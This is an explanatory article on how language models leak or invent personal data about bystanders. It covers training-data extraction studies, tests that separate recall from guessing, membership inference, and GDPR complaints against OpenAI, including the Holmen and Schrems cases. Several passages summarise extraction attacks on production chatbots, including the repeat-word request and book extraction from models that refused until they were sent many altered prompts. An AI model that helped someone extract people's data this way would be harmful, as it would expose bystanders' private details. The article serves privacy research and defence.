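### What OpenAI changed

The team noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the usual 90-day wait. Soon afterwards, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT now flagged the request as a possible breach of its rules. Business Today's *ChatGPT will take serious offense if you ask it to repeat a word* (Chakravarti, 2023) reported that a similar request produced an error message. OpenAI's written rules, last updated in March 2023, did not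 mention such requests.

Blocking the request made this method harder to use, but it did not remove any memorized text from the model. The companion post draws on the distinction in software security between an exploit, which is one way of attacking a system, and a vulnerability, which is the flaw that makes the attack possible. Here the model has memorized training data and can be pushed out of its assistant behaviour, and filtering one kind of request fixes neither problem. A later version of the study supports this view. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo alignment and recover thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT.

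### What the counts mean for one bystander

Both studies give lower bounds. Carlini and colleagues call theirs extremely loose, since they inspected only 1,800 of 600,000 samples. In the ChatGPT study, over 93% of the extracted passages came out only once. This suggests that much more remained, because the same passages would have kept coming back if the team had nearly exhausted the model's memorized text. A statistical method based on this reasoning gave a minimum of 1.5 million memorized 50-token sequences. The method is known to underestimate when it has little data, and from a comparison with GPT-J the team thought the true figure was probably in the hundreds of millions.

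None of these figures gives the probability that a model will output Nuala's number. To estimate that, researchers would need to know which people are in the training data, choose some at random and try to extract each person's details. Both teams instead collected whatever came out. Text that comes out easily tends to be repeated often in the training data, so the people it mentions are not typical of everyone there.

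The GPT-2 study also showed that extraction depends heavily on the prompt. Carlini and colleagues found 273 of their memorized passages by prompting the model with snippets of web text, but they could not reliably reproduce any of these from the same snippet. When they supplied all the text leading up to each passage, the model reproduced nearly all of them. A stranger who knows only Nuala's name would not have that text.

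Memorization is only one way a chatbot can expose a bystander. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, classified 1,322 research papers on privacy and AI and found that 92% dealt with memorization or with protecting users' chats through cryptography. They think other risks are more pressing, such as tools that search the web and assemble scattered details about a person. In one of their examples, a research tool found the name of someone's cat, a detail people use to recover passwords, in a comment hidden in a web page's code. An extraction study would not detect this, because the name comes from a page the tool reads when a user asks, not from memorized training data.

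### Newer production models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a well-known book and asked it to continue word for word. If it did, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the original request, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers sent many altered versions of it.

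The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. By that measure they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter. Most of their attempts on other books recovered less than 10%. They told the companies in September 2025, and the method still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day disclosure period ended in December.

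The results show that safeguards still did not reliably prevent extraction in 2025. But the findings are hard to generalize to bystanders' personal data, because the researchers mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorized heavily. Text from a famous novel also appears on far more web pages than a treasurer's phone number.

There appears to be no published count of personal data for these four models or their successors comparable to the 16.9% for ChatGPT. One reason is that such data is hard to verify. Researchers without the training data can be confident that a 100-word passage is a copy, because a model would not produce it by chance. A phone number is too short for that, so they would have to find it in another collection and rule out a lucky guess. The companies could run the test themselves, since they have the training data and the models from before alignment.

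### Diffusion language models

All the models above produce text from left to right. Diffusion language models, which are newer and less common, start with a text in which some or all tokens are blank and fill in the blanks over several steps, in any order. Two teams have compared how much personal data these models retain.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data. They then trained both further on the Enron emails and prompted them with the 100 tokens before each of 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers. They calculated whether 10,000 attempts at each prompt would produce the address or number.

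If a single attempt succeeds with probability *q*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 10,000 attempts, this reaches 50% when *q* is only about 1 in 14,400. By this generous standard, the left-to-right model had memorized 213 email addresses and 5 phone numbers, and the diffusion model had memorized 16 email addresses and no phone numbers. LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters and about 150 times as much training text as the smaller models, had memorized 179 email addresses and 23 phone numbers after the same further training.

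Wang and Asokan (2026) argue in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* that this test favours diffusion models because it supplies only the text before the missing item, whereas a diffusion model can also use the text after it. They therefore consider an attacker who has a copy of the training documents with the personal data blacked out, for instance because a court ordered their release, and asks the model to fill in the gaps.

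The researchers trained LLaDA further on 10,000 Enron messages. It then recovered 16.3% of the email addresses from the preceding text alone and 40.5% from the text on both sides. Before this training it had recovered only 1.4%, so it learned most of the addresses from the messages rather than guessing them. LLaMA-2, a left-to-right model of similar size, recovered 35.9% from the preceding text. When they also used the text after the address to choose among its answers, LLaMA-2 recovered about 50%, still more than LLaDA.

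These rates apply to a small set of messages that each model trained on five times shortly before the test. Wang and Asokan could not test the web text from the original training because LLaDA's developers have not published it. For a bystander, the result matters most when an organisation trains a model on its own files and later releases redacted copies of them. If the club's newsletters were among those files, blacking out Nuala's number in the released copies might not hide it from someone with access to the model.

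## Testing whether open models recall personal data or guess it

When a chatbot gives out someone's correct email address, the model may have memorized the address or guessed it from the person's name. The researchers who tested ChatGPT could only compare its output with web text they had gathered themselves. With open models whose developers published the training data, researchers can look up whether an address was in the data, how often it occurred and what text came before it. They can also test the model on addresses that were not in the data, or plant invented biographies in the data before training a model.

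### What raises memorization

Memorization increases with model size, prompt length and repetition in the training data. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* measured how model size and prompt length affect memorization of personal data. The table gives the share of its 483 confirmed items that each Pythia model reproduced exactly. The group sizes are calculated from the published percentages.

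| Parameters | Email addresses (214) | IP addresses (127) | Phone numbers (61) | Phone numbers with +1 (81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 410 million | 8.4% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 16.4% | 11.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

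The rate for email addresses rose more than eightfold as model size increased to 2.8 billion parameters, then levelled off. There were few phone numbers, and their rate showed no clear trend. The largest model's rates of 3.3% and 4.9% amount to six phone numbers.

The researchers also shortened the prompt from 80 tokens to 40, 20 and 10. For this test they gave partial credit for near misses, on a scale from 0 (nothing matches) to 1 (an exact copy). Scores fell as the prompts got shorter, but the largest model still averaged 0.34 with ten tokens. An email address with the right provider or a phone number with the right area code earns part of a point, so this average does not mean the model got a third of the items right. The models reproduced area codes about five times as often as whole phone numbers, perhaps because the text before a number often names the town.

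Researchers can measure the effect of repetition more easily if they decide how often each text occurs. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens of web text. They planted biographies, many of them invented, that included details such as name, nationality and birthday, and randomly assigned each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed web pages that matched the planted texts to keep the counts accurate. Memorization depended on the number of copies relative to the size of the training set, so a password that occurs once is memorized better if the training set is smaller. Models could also forget details that appeared only early in training.

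Wei and colleagues advise developers to dilute sensitive data with more text and to place it early in training. Dilution lowers the risk for each person, but a developer who dilutes by scraping more pages also collects data about more bystanders, and perhaps more copies of the same phone number.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how many copies of a detail the training data must contain before a model will reproduce it when prompted. They studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. In one experiment they put the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers into the data 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, then prompted a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with the text that had preceded each one. The model reproduced none of them after one copy, 36% after five, 90%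 after ten and 98% after fifty. Training went through the data three times, so the model was trained on even the single copies three times.

Other models needed more copies to reproduce an item. In the main experiment, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reproduced 64% of the items that occurred ten times. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reproduced almost none of those and reached 62% only for items that occurred fifty times.

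Two other studies of fine-tuned models found that repetition mattered less. In the data behind *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), no item occurred ten times or more, and successful reconstruction also depended on the kind of data and how it related to the prompt. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that frequency predicted memorization poorly, while language and model size both made a difference. These findings are compatible with Noor and colleagues' curves if repetition matters little for the first few copies and a great deal after that. The number of copies at which it begins to matter differs between models, so no single limit is safe for all of them.

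A model is unlikely to retain a bystander's phone number from one obscure page, and much more likely to retain one that a footer, a directory and a few copycat sites have repeated hundreds of times. But a dataset that combines many crawls, such as FineWeb, can contain dozens of copies of one page. Repetition also isn't always necessary, since GPT-2 reproduced six usernames from a single document. And if an organisation fine-tunes a model on a small set of its own files, each mention has far more weight than it would among trillions of tokens.

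A model may still produce an answer about someone who hardly appears in its training data. Staufer (2025) explains in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models often group rarely mentioned people together, which limits their ability to reconstruct details unique to one of them. If asked about Nuala, such a model would probably answer with details typical of people with similar names.

### Separating recall from a guess

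The Pythia rates for email addresses may include many guesses of this kind, since the prompt often contains the owner's name.

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a test to distinguish recall from guessing. They used three models with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, all trained on mC4, a public collection of web text in many languages. From mC4 they collected passages in 32 languages that linked a name to an email address and a phone number. They gave each model the 100 tokens before the address or number and took its most likely continuation.

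For each item they calculated an overlap cue, the share of the answer that the prompt already gives away:

*c*(*s*, *p*) = LCS(*s*, *p*) / |*s*|

Here *s* is the email address or phone number, *p* is the prompt, and |*s*| is the number of characters in *s*. LCS(*s*, *p*) is the length of their longest common substring, the longest unbroken run of characters that appears in both. The calculation ignores capitalization, spaces and punctuation, and for phone numbers it uses only digits. The cue ranges from 0, when the prompt shares no characters with *s*, to 1, when it contains all of *s*.

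An email address has two parts, so the researchers calculate one cue for the part before the @ sign (*l*) and one for the domain without its ending, such as .com (*d*). They then average the two, weighted by length:

*c* = (|*l*| × *c*(*l*, *p*) + |*d*| × *c*(*d*, *p*)) / (|*l*| + |*d*|)

The cue-limited hit rate is the share of exact answers among items whose cue is below a chosen limit τ:

HR(τ) = P(output contains *s* | *c*(*s*, *p*) < τ)

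Suppose Nuala Tarrant's Gmail address is her first name, a full stop and her surname. A tester gives the model the prompt "name: Nuala Tarrant, email:", which becomes "namenualatarrantemail" without spaces and punctuation. The first part of her address becomes "nualatarrant", and the prompt contains all 12 characters, so its cue is 12/12 = 1. The prompt also contains "mail", four of the five letters in the domain "gmail", so the domain's cue is 0.8. The cue for the whole address is (12 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) / 17, or about 0.94. A correct answer would be weak evidence of memorization, because a model that had never seen Nuala's name in training could guess the address from the most common format and provider. A test with a cue limit of 0.5 therefore excludes her.

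If her address began with "coxswain52" instead, the longest run of characters that part shared with the prompt would be "ai", two out of ten. The cue for the whole address would be (10 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.8) / 15 = 0.4. She would stay in the test, and a correct answer would be strong evidence of recall, because nothing in her name suggests "coxswain52".

Without a limit on the cue, the 13-billion-parameter model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses (527) and 0.23% of the phone numbers (118). The average cue was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for the rest. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among items with a cue below 0.5, the hit rate was close to zero in every language. The researchers read through the phone numbers the model got right and found that many of the prompts already contained most of the digits, for instance in a fax number that differed from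 the phone number only at the end.

The detailed results include a few correct answers with low cues, such as an English phone number (0.20), a Swedish one (0.33) and a Belarusian email address (0). These are the best candidates for recall, but they are a tiny part of the 645 correct answers.

The researchers also prompted the models with a name alone, or with a name and one other contact detail. The largest model got 172 email addresses right across six prompt wordings, about 0.06% of its attempts, and 143 of them were Gmail addresses. It also got 12 phone numbers right, all Russian, and in each case the email address in the prompt contained the phone number's digits.

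The most convincing evidence for guessing comes from another 16,826 passages whose email addresses were not in the training data. The model got these addresses right about as often as training addresses with a similar cue. If it had memorized many of the training addresses, it should have done clearly better on those.

### Whether earlier tests overstate or understate leakage

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated the privacy risk. They repeated part of those studies with GPT-J and the Enron emails. The model reproduced 333 addresses (0.95%), and the average cue score was again higher for these addresses (0.77) than for the ones it got wrong (0.55).

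A strong objection to studies that prompt a model with text containing someone's name and count every correct email address as memorized is that the model may have guessed the address from the name. This objection applies to the email column of the Pythia results, since that study did not control for cues. It applies less to the IP addresses, which a name does not reveal, although a model might guess one from a log file that lists nearly identical addresses one after another.

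There are also reasons to think the new test misses real memorization. The models are small and old by the standards of 2026. Each had one attempt per prompt, while Nasr and colleagues found that GPT-J could produce passages that a test of this kind had missed. The cue limit also excludes everyone whose address resembles their name, though a model may have memorized some of those addresses. Luo and colleagues did not try specialized attacks or study models after fine-tuning. The request that extracted contact details from ChatGPT named nobody, so cues in the prompt cannot explain that result.

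Luo and colleagues ran one test without cues, asking the models for lists of email addresses and phone numbers. The largest model wrote 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, fewer than 0.3% of those it produced. Many of the outputs were generic addresses, such as ones beginning with "info". At that rate, the model wrote about 740,000 phone numbers, so some of the matches may be coincidences.

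The disagreement is partly about whom the figures describe. A near-zero average over tens of thousands of passages means that a model will probably not recall the phone number of a person picked at random. The model could still recall the number of someone whose details appear on hundreds of pages, and extraction studies mostly find people like that. Luo and colleagues' near-zero rate is therefore a reasonable guide for Nuala if her number is on one page, but a poor one if it is in a footer that many sites have copied.

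### Extraction in other languages

More recent work on newer models found higher rates. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took English passages from the Common Crawl part of the Pile that contained 4,695 email addresses, 3,000 phone numbers and 9,005 Twitter handles. They prompted the models with the 200 tokens before each item, first in English and then in machine translations into French, Italian, Spanish and German. To check whether the models could have seen the translations before, they searched the web for 200 translated passages per type of data and found no exact copies.

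The table shows how many items three of the seven models reproduced from the English prompts and from the French ones. The percentage is the French count divided by the English count.

| Model | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Twitter handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 329 → 195 (59%) | 388 → 111 (29%) | 548 → 492 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 328 → 210 (64%) | 285 → 54 (19%) | 591 → 479 (81%) |
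| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 726 → 121 (17%) | 495 → 18 (4%) | 1,020 → 426 (42%) |

Llama and Qwen are multilingual, while GPT-J's developers trained it mainly on English. Italian and Spanish gave similar results to French. German gave lower results for most of the data, and Qwen's count for phone numbers fell to 10.

A prompt translated into French still contains the person's name and any digits from the original, so a model could guess from the same hints in both languages. However, GPT-J failed on most of the prompts it had answered correctly in English once they were translated, which suggests that many of its English answers did not come from the name alone. It may also be worse at processing French.

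The researchers then reworded the English passages, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary and the order in which people and things appear. With these prompts, the models reproduced only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and Twitter handles as with the original passages. With passages reworded in another language, they reproduced about a tenth as many. If the models had been guessing from names, a rewording that kept the names should have reduced these numbers much less. This supports recall, although a reworded passage may also be a weaker cue for the address.

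So developers who check for leaks only in English will miss some, particularly in multilingual models. The drop after rewording is mildly reassuring for bystanders, because most strangers do not have the original text.

Models may also memorize text in some languages more than in others. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, fine-tuned small models on 10,000 medical sentences in each of four languages. Given five-word prompts, the Italian model reproduced more than 8,000 different pieces of text and the English one fewer than 1,000. But each language had a different starting model, so the gap may come from the models rather than the languages.

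### When a guess is correct

The difference between recall and guessing matters for judging how much a model has stored, but it matters less to someone who receives unwanted emails. A stalker can use a correct email address from a chatbot whether the model memorized it or inferred it from the person's name.

The difference also affects which remedies work. A developer who removes Nuala's page from the next training set can stop a model from recalling her number, but the model may still guess her email address if it follows the usual pattern. An output filter can block the answer in both cases.

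A chatbot that guesses an address like that adds little, since anyone who knows her name could make the same guess. A guess does more harm when it concerns something people would not easily work out. Mireshghallah and Li treat such inference as a separate kind of privacy incident, in which the model deduces a bystander's age or location from a text or photograph that a user supplies. The bystander's data need not be in the training set.

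Models also guess correctly about people who are not famous. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o predicted 11 of 50 features of everyday people with at least 60% accuracy, in two studies with a total of 458 participants. Some features are easy to guess from a name, and 60% is not much better than chance for a question with two possible answers. But a user who sees only the answer cannot tell that it is a guess. The participants did not consider every output a privacy violation, but they wanted control over what models associate with their names.

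### How other people's data changes what leaks

What a model reveals about one person also depends on who else's data is in the training set. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron collection, each exactly once. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of unrelated web text and counted the Enron addresses in its output.

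To test the effect of adding people, the researchers made ten datasets. The first contained a tenth of the addresses, the second added another tenth, and so on. The model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57, and the one trained on all of them revealed 283. The extra addresses also made the earlier ones easier to extract. Addresses from the first tenth were extracted up to about 7.5 times as often, although nothing about them in the data had changed. Of 45 comparisons between a smaller and a larger dataset, 41 showed an increase of this kind.

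Removing addresses also exposed new ones. The researchers deleted every address that the model had revealed, retrained it from the same starting point and gave it the same prompts. The deleted addresses no longer came out, but others did. The researchers repeated this until no more appeared, which took four rounds. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Training can give slightly different results each time, so they retrained the model five times without deleting anything. Each of these models revealed fewer different addresses than the models retrained after deletions.

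Borkar and colleagues think the original model was already close to revealing the new addresses. It had given them almost as high a probability as the ones it revealed, and once the first group was gone, the next most probable group was revealed instead. An earlier study of image classifiers called this the onion effect.

A model that does not reveal an address at first can also start to do so after further training on other text. The researchers found 177 such cases and repeated the later training without any text that contained the names in those addresses. Only 10 of the addresses then came out. A model could therefore begin to give out Nuala's address because a developer kept training it on data about other people called Nuala or Tarrant.

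These experiments used small models, short fine-tuning runs and addresses from one collection, so it isn't clear how large the effects would be in a model trained on trillions of tokens. Still, a developer who deletes one person's data and retrains should test the new model for other people's data as well as for the deleted details.

### What membership inference can establish

A bystander could use membership inference to find out whether a developer trained on a particular page, but it works badly on large models. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on about 24,500 passages containing email addresses, with half of the passages taken from the training data. One method, their own, replaces the personal details with invented ones and compares the model's predictions for the two versions.

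The researchers scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the methods scored between 0.50 and 0.60, and the average for English was 0.525. These figures are slightly inflated because they replaced any score below 0.5 with one equally far above it, so random variation could only raise the result.

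The methods did little better than chance even when they flagged only the passages they scored as most likely to be training data. When set to wrongly flag just 1% of unseen passages, they caught only 1.3% to 1.7% of the training passages. Suppose a tester has 10,000 passages, half of them from the training data. The method would flag about 50 unseen passages and about 75 training passages. A flagged passage would then have a 60% chance of having been in the training data, up from 50% before the test, which would be weak evidence in a complaint to a regulator.

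Membership inference works better on models that a developer has fine-tuned on a small dataset, though not always. Mishra and colleagues reached an accuracy of only 0.50 to 0.59 in their medical experiments. In some of Noor and colleagues' experiments, the best method scored above 0.96 at telling training items from unseen ones. The same method scored only 0.54 at predicting which email addresses and phone numbers they could extract. A simpler measure, the model's prediction error on each item, scored 0.69 on that task.

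A negative result does not show that the developer left a page out of the training data. Researchers could check the methods described here only because the training data was public. Most commercial models' training data is not public, so a bystander who wants to know whether it included a page will usually have to ask the developer.

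## The complaints about what ChatGPT says of named people

Several people in Europe have asked OpenAI what data it holds about them, or asked it to correct one of ChatGPT's answers, and then complained to a data protection authority about the reply. The most serious complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge.

### The answer about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

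Holmen asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" noyb (2025), a Vienna nonprofit that brings data protection cases for individuals, reproduces the answer in the complaint it filed on his behalf. The answer described him as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. According to the answer, a court had convicted him of murdering them and of trying to murder a third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

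The events in the story never happened, but Trondheim is Holmen's home town and he does have three sons. According to the complaint, the gap between the sons' ages in the story is also close to the real one. In BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen says some people think "there is no smoke without fire", and he worries that a reader could believe the story.

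noyb filed the complaint on 20 March 2025 with Datatilsynet, the data protection authority in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU. It alleges one violation, of the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d). Besides requiring accurate data, that article obliges the controller to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb asks Datatilsynet for three things:

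- an order that OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune its model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen (Article 58(2)(d));
- a temporary limit on processing his data during the investigation (Article 58(2)(f));
- a fine, which for this kind of violation can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Holmen had already complained to OpenAI directly and received what noyb calls a template answer. noyb also treats OpenAI's warning that "Output may not always be accurate" as an admission that the model cannot comply with Article 5. That goes too far, because a controller can take every reasonable step and still make mistakes.

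The request for fine-tuning is also odd for a private person. If "accurate results" means correct facts about Holmen, OpenAI would have to collect his details and train them into a model that anyone can question. He would be better off if ChatGPT answered that it had no information about him.

### Why true and false details come together

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* points out that it is unclear how ChatGPT came to include the correct details. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that noyb checked newspaper archives for a real crime behind the story and found none.

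A model favours words that are likely to follow the text so far. On the web, a short biography that answers a "Who is" question about a named person is usually about someone notable. A Norwegian name makes a Norwegian city likely, and Norway has few large ones, so Trondheim is an unremarkable guess. Once the answer mentioned a "tragic event", words typical of crime reports became likely too, including a 21-year sentence, the maximum according to the answer. The answer also contradicts itself, beginning with a father of two boys and ending with a third son, a mistake that someone copying from a file on Holmen would be unlikely to make.

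The three sons are harder to explain as a guess. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of naming the right town and a one in twenty chance of giving a man the right number and sex of children. It would get both right for about one person in 200. But many people ask chatbots about themselves, and those who see striking matches are more likely to complain, so the match could still be chance. The other possibilities are that the model had memorized something about the family, or that ChatGPT used details Holmen had typed in earlier, though the complaint does not mention him doing so. OpenAI could narrow this down by searching its training data for his name.

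A real connection between a person and a topic can also produce a false accusation. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes a case in which a chatbot presented a veteran trial journalist as the criminal in the cases he had covered. GPT-2 made a similar mistake when it named a victim of one shooting as the killer in another case. Nuala Tarrant could be at risk for the same reason. Local newspapers rarely write about a club treasurer unless money is missing, so a model with only her name and role to go on might produce a story about embezzlement.

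### How common such answers are

Researchers have not measured how often chatbots invent crimes for private people. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (noyb, 2024) cites a New York Times report that chatbots invent information between 3% and 27% of the time. OpenAI told the Italian authority that a November 2023 study had put ChatGPT's rate among the lowest of the main services. Both are general measures, so they do not show how often answers about named people are false.

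The 2026 audit by Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues comes closer, because it tested answers about ordinary people. On 39 of the 50 personal features it covered, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer more than 40% of the time, though many of those errors are presumably harmless.

An audit of that size could not measure how often the worst errors happen. If auditors check *n* people and find no case of some error, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. If the audit had found no invented crimes among its 458 participants, the rate would probably be below 1 in 150, but it could still be far from zero. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, auditors would need about 30,000 people, each of whom would have to check whether the answer about them was false. Even at that rate, ChatGPT would falsely accuse a hundred of every million people whose names users look up.

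### What web search changes

ChatGPT no longer accuses Holmen of murder. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), this is because it now searches the web when a user asks who someone is. If a chatbot answers from a page it has just opened, a false statement can usually be traced to that page and its author, and the person can ask the site to correct it.

Search does not change the model's weights, however, so the model could still produce the story when it answers without searching, for instance in another company's product that has no search tool. A search may also find little about a private person, or find pages about someone else with the same name. In Holmen's case, news reports about the complaint now put his name next to the accusation. The reports say the accusation is false, but later crawls can pick them up, and a model trained on them could associate him with the crime more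 strongly than before.

The original conversation also remains in ChatGPT, according to the complaint. noyb adds that OpenAI uses conversations for training by default, so the false answer could become training data.

### Rights written for records

If a rowing club's membership list has the wrong birthday for a member, the secretary can find her entry, show it to her and correct it. The GDPR's rights of access (Article 15) and correction (Article 16) work well for such records. A chatbot's developer has no such entry. It has the training text, which may mention a person many times or not at all, and the model's weights, in which nobody can look up a name. The false statement may appear only when somebody asks the chatbot a question.

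noyb's first complaint against OpenAI, filed with the Austrian authority in April 2024, is about this problem. The complainant is an unnamed public figure, who Fortune (2024) reports is Max Schrems, noyb's founder. When asked for his birthday, ChatGPT repeatedly gave wrong dates instead of answering that it did not know. A model that has not stored the date and guesses a day of the year will be right about once in 365 attempts.

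Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase his birth date. According to noyb, the company replied that correction was not possible. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but this would block everything about him, not only his birthday. A complete block would deprive the public of almost nothing in Holmen's case, but for Schrems, a well-known campaigner, it would also remove accurate information that people have good reason to look up.

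OpenAI described its options less strictly to the Italian authority in November 2023, when it said that it corrects inaccurate answers where possible, for example by fine-tuning, and otherwise keeps the person's information out of the output. Both accounts can be true if fine-tuning sometimes works but OpenAI could not make it work for this one date. But Schrems could not tell from the company's reply whether it had tried.

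His complaint also relies on the right of access under Article 15, which entitles a person to a copy of their data and any available information about its source. According to noyb, OpenAI disclosed no data, sources or recipients. OpenAI sent a further reply in June 2024, which noyb still considered incomplete.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes how OpenAI handled a request from someone in the Netherlands, who had asked in June 2023 for a copy of all their personal data used to train any model. OpenAI replied that it does not link the information in its training data to particular identities and has no index like a search engine's for finding data about one person. It can search for a specific identifier that it has verified, such as an email address, but this would miss other information "incidentally included" about the same person.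 It searched for the complainant's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training.

The complainant had already told OpenAI they were dissatisfied because the system did not make their data easy to access. The Irish authority asked the complainant to say if they were not satisfied with the outcome, received no reply, and closed the complaint as settled. The record shows what OpenAI offers, but not whether the Irish authority considers it enough.

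The reply also shows that OpenAI can search its training text for a string, so access is not impossible. A search for "Arve Hjalmar Holmen" might find pages that mention his sons. If it found none, that would suggest the model had guessed. A search for a common name would return pages about many people, and OpenAI would have to work out which ones concerned the requester, perhaps by asking for more details. noyb argues that the company could at least keep records of its sources.

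The Polish privacy researcher Łukasz Olejnik made a broader complaint. *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (Olejnik, 2023) alleges that OpenAI breached the principles of lawfulness, fairness and transparency and failed to respect his right of access. On his blog, he calls Article 25, which requires controllers to build data protection into the design of their systems, especially important to the case. Relying on Article 25 avoids some of the difficulty with records, because the authority can ask whether OpenAI should have built ChatGPT so that it could answer requests like his, without having to find a wrong entry to correct. Poland's authority has been investigating since 2023.

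### "Only probable text" and "check important information"

OpenAI has not yet had to defend the Holmen answer in a published decision, but it answered similar criticism in Italy. In its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Italian data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), records OpenAI's argument that the model behind ChatGPT does not rely on a database, but consists of strings of numbers and code that tend to link a word to the most probable next one. OpenAI considers data "dematerialised" once it has been split into tokens for training.

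This may matter for deciding whether the weights contain personal data, but Holmen's complaint doesn't depend on that. The answer he received contained his full name, his home town and claims about him. Information need not be true to be personal data, and a right to correct data would make little sense if false data did not count. How the information was produced doesn't matter much either. A credit score is the output of a statistical formula, and it is still personal data about the borrower.

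A developer could argue more convincingly that Article 5 judges accuracy in relation to the purpose of the processing, and that a language model's purpose is to produce plausible text. That is reasonable when a user wants a short story about a Norwegian crime, but not when a user asks who a named person is. noyb argues that a system which cannot produce accurate results about individuals should not be used to generate data about them. Taken literally, this would rule out every general chatbot, since all of them make some mistakes.

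Much therefore depends on which steps are reasonable. OpenAI told the Garante that it had trained its GPT models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about anyone except public figures. It could also train them to answer "I don't know" when asked about a person they have little information on. But a model would then have to detect when its information is thin, and it may be as confident about an invented biography as about a real one.

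Limiting personal data in training does not solve this either. OpenAI told the Garante that it leaves out websites with large amounts of personal data, and that its models learn only from information that appears several times on the web, to reduce the processing of data about ordinary people. This should make a model less likely to recall Nuala's phone number. But a model that has learned nothing about her can only invent an answer, unless it has learned to decline the question.

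OpenAI also relies on its warnings that ChatGPT may be inaccurate. ChatGPT has shown users such a warning since its launch in November 2022, and OpenAI repeated it in its help pages and later in its terms of service. The interface also displays the instruction to "check important information". noyb replies that a company cannot avoid a legal duty by announcing that it may not meet it.

The warning may help a user who is checking a recipe, but it is less useful in a case like Holmen's because it applies equally to every answer and doesn't show which sentence is false. A neighbour or employer who reads the false claim that he killed his sons can't easily disprove it, since the absence of news reports proves little. The warning is also addressed to the user, while the person harmed by a false answer is often someone else, who never saw the warning or agreed to anything. A court or authority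 could reasonably count the warning as one of OpenAI's steps, but it would be a weak one by itself.

noyb's reply to blocking is less convincing in Holmen's case. It argues that a filter only hides false information, which OpenAI continues to process internally. That may be right for a false date copied from a web page into the training data. If no page ever said that Holmen was a murderer, there may be no stored falsehood to erase, only a tendency to write crime stories after certain words. noyb says that nobody can be sure the output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model, but a model retrained on the same kind of text could invent the story again.

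### The Italian fine and its annulment

Italy's investigation of ChatGPT went further than any of these individual complaints, though it never reached a decision on accuracy. The Garante began it in March 2023, after a bug showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. On 30 March the Garante temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

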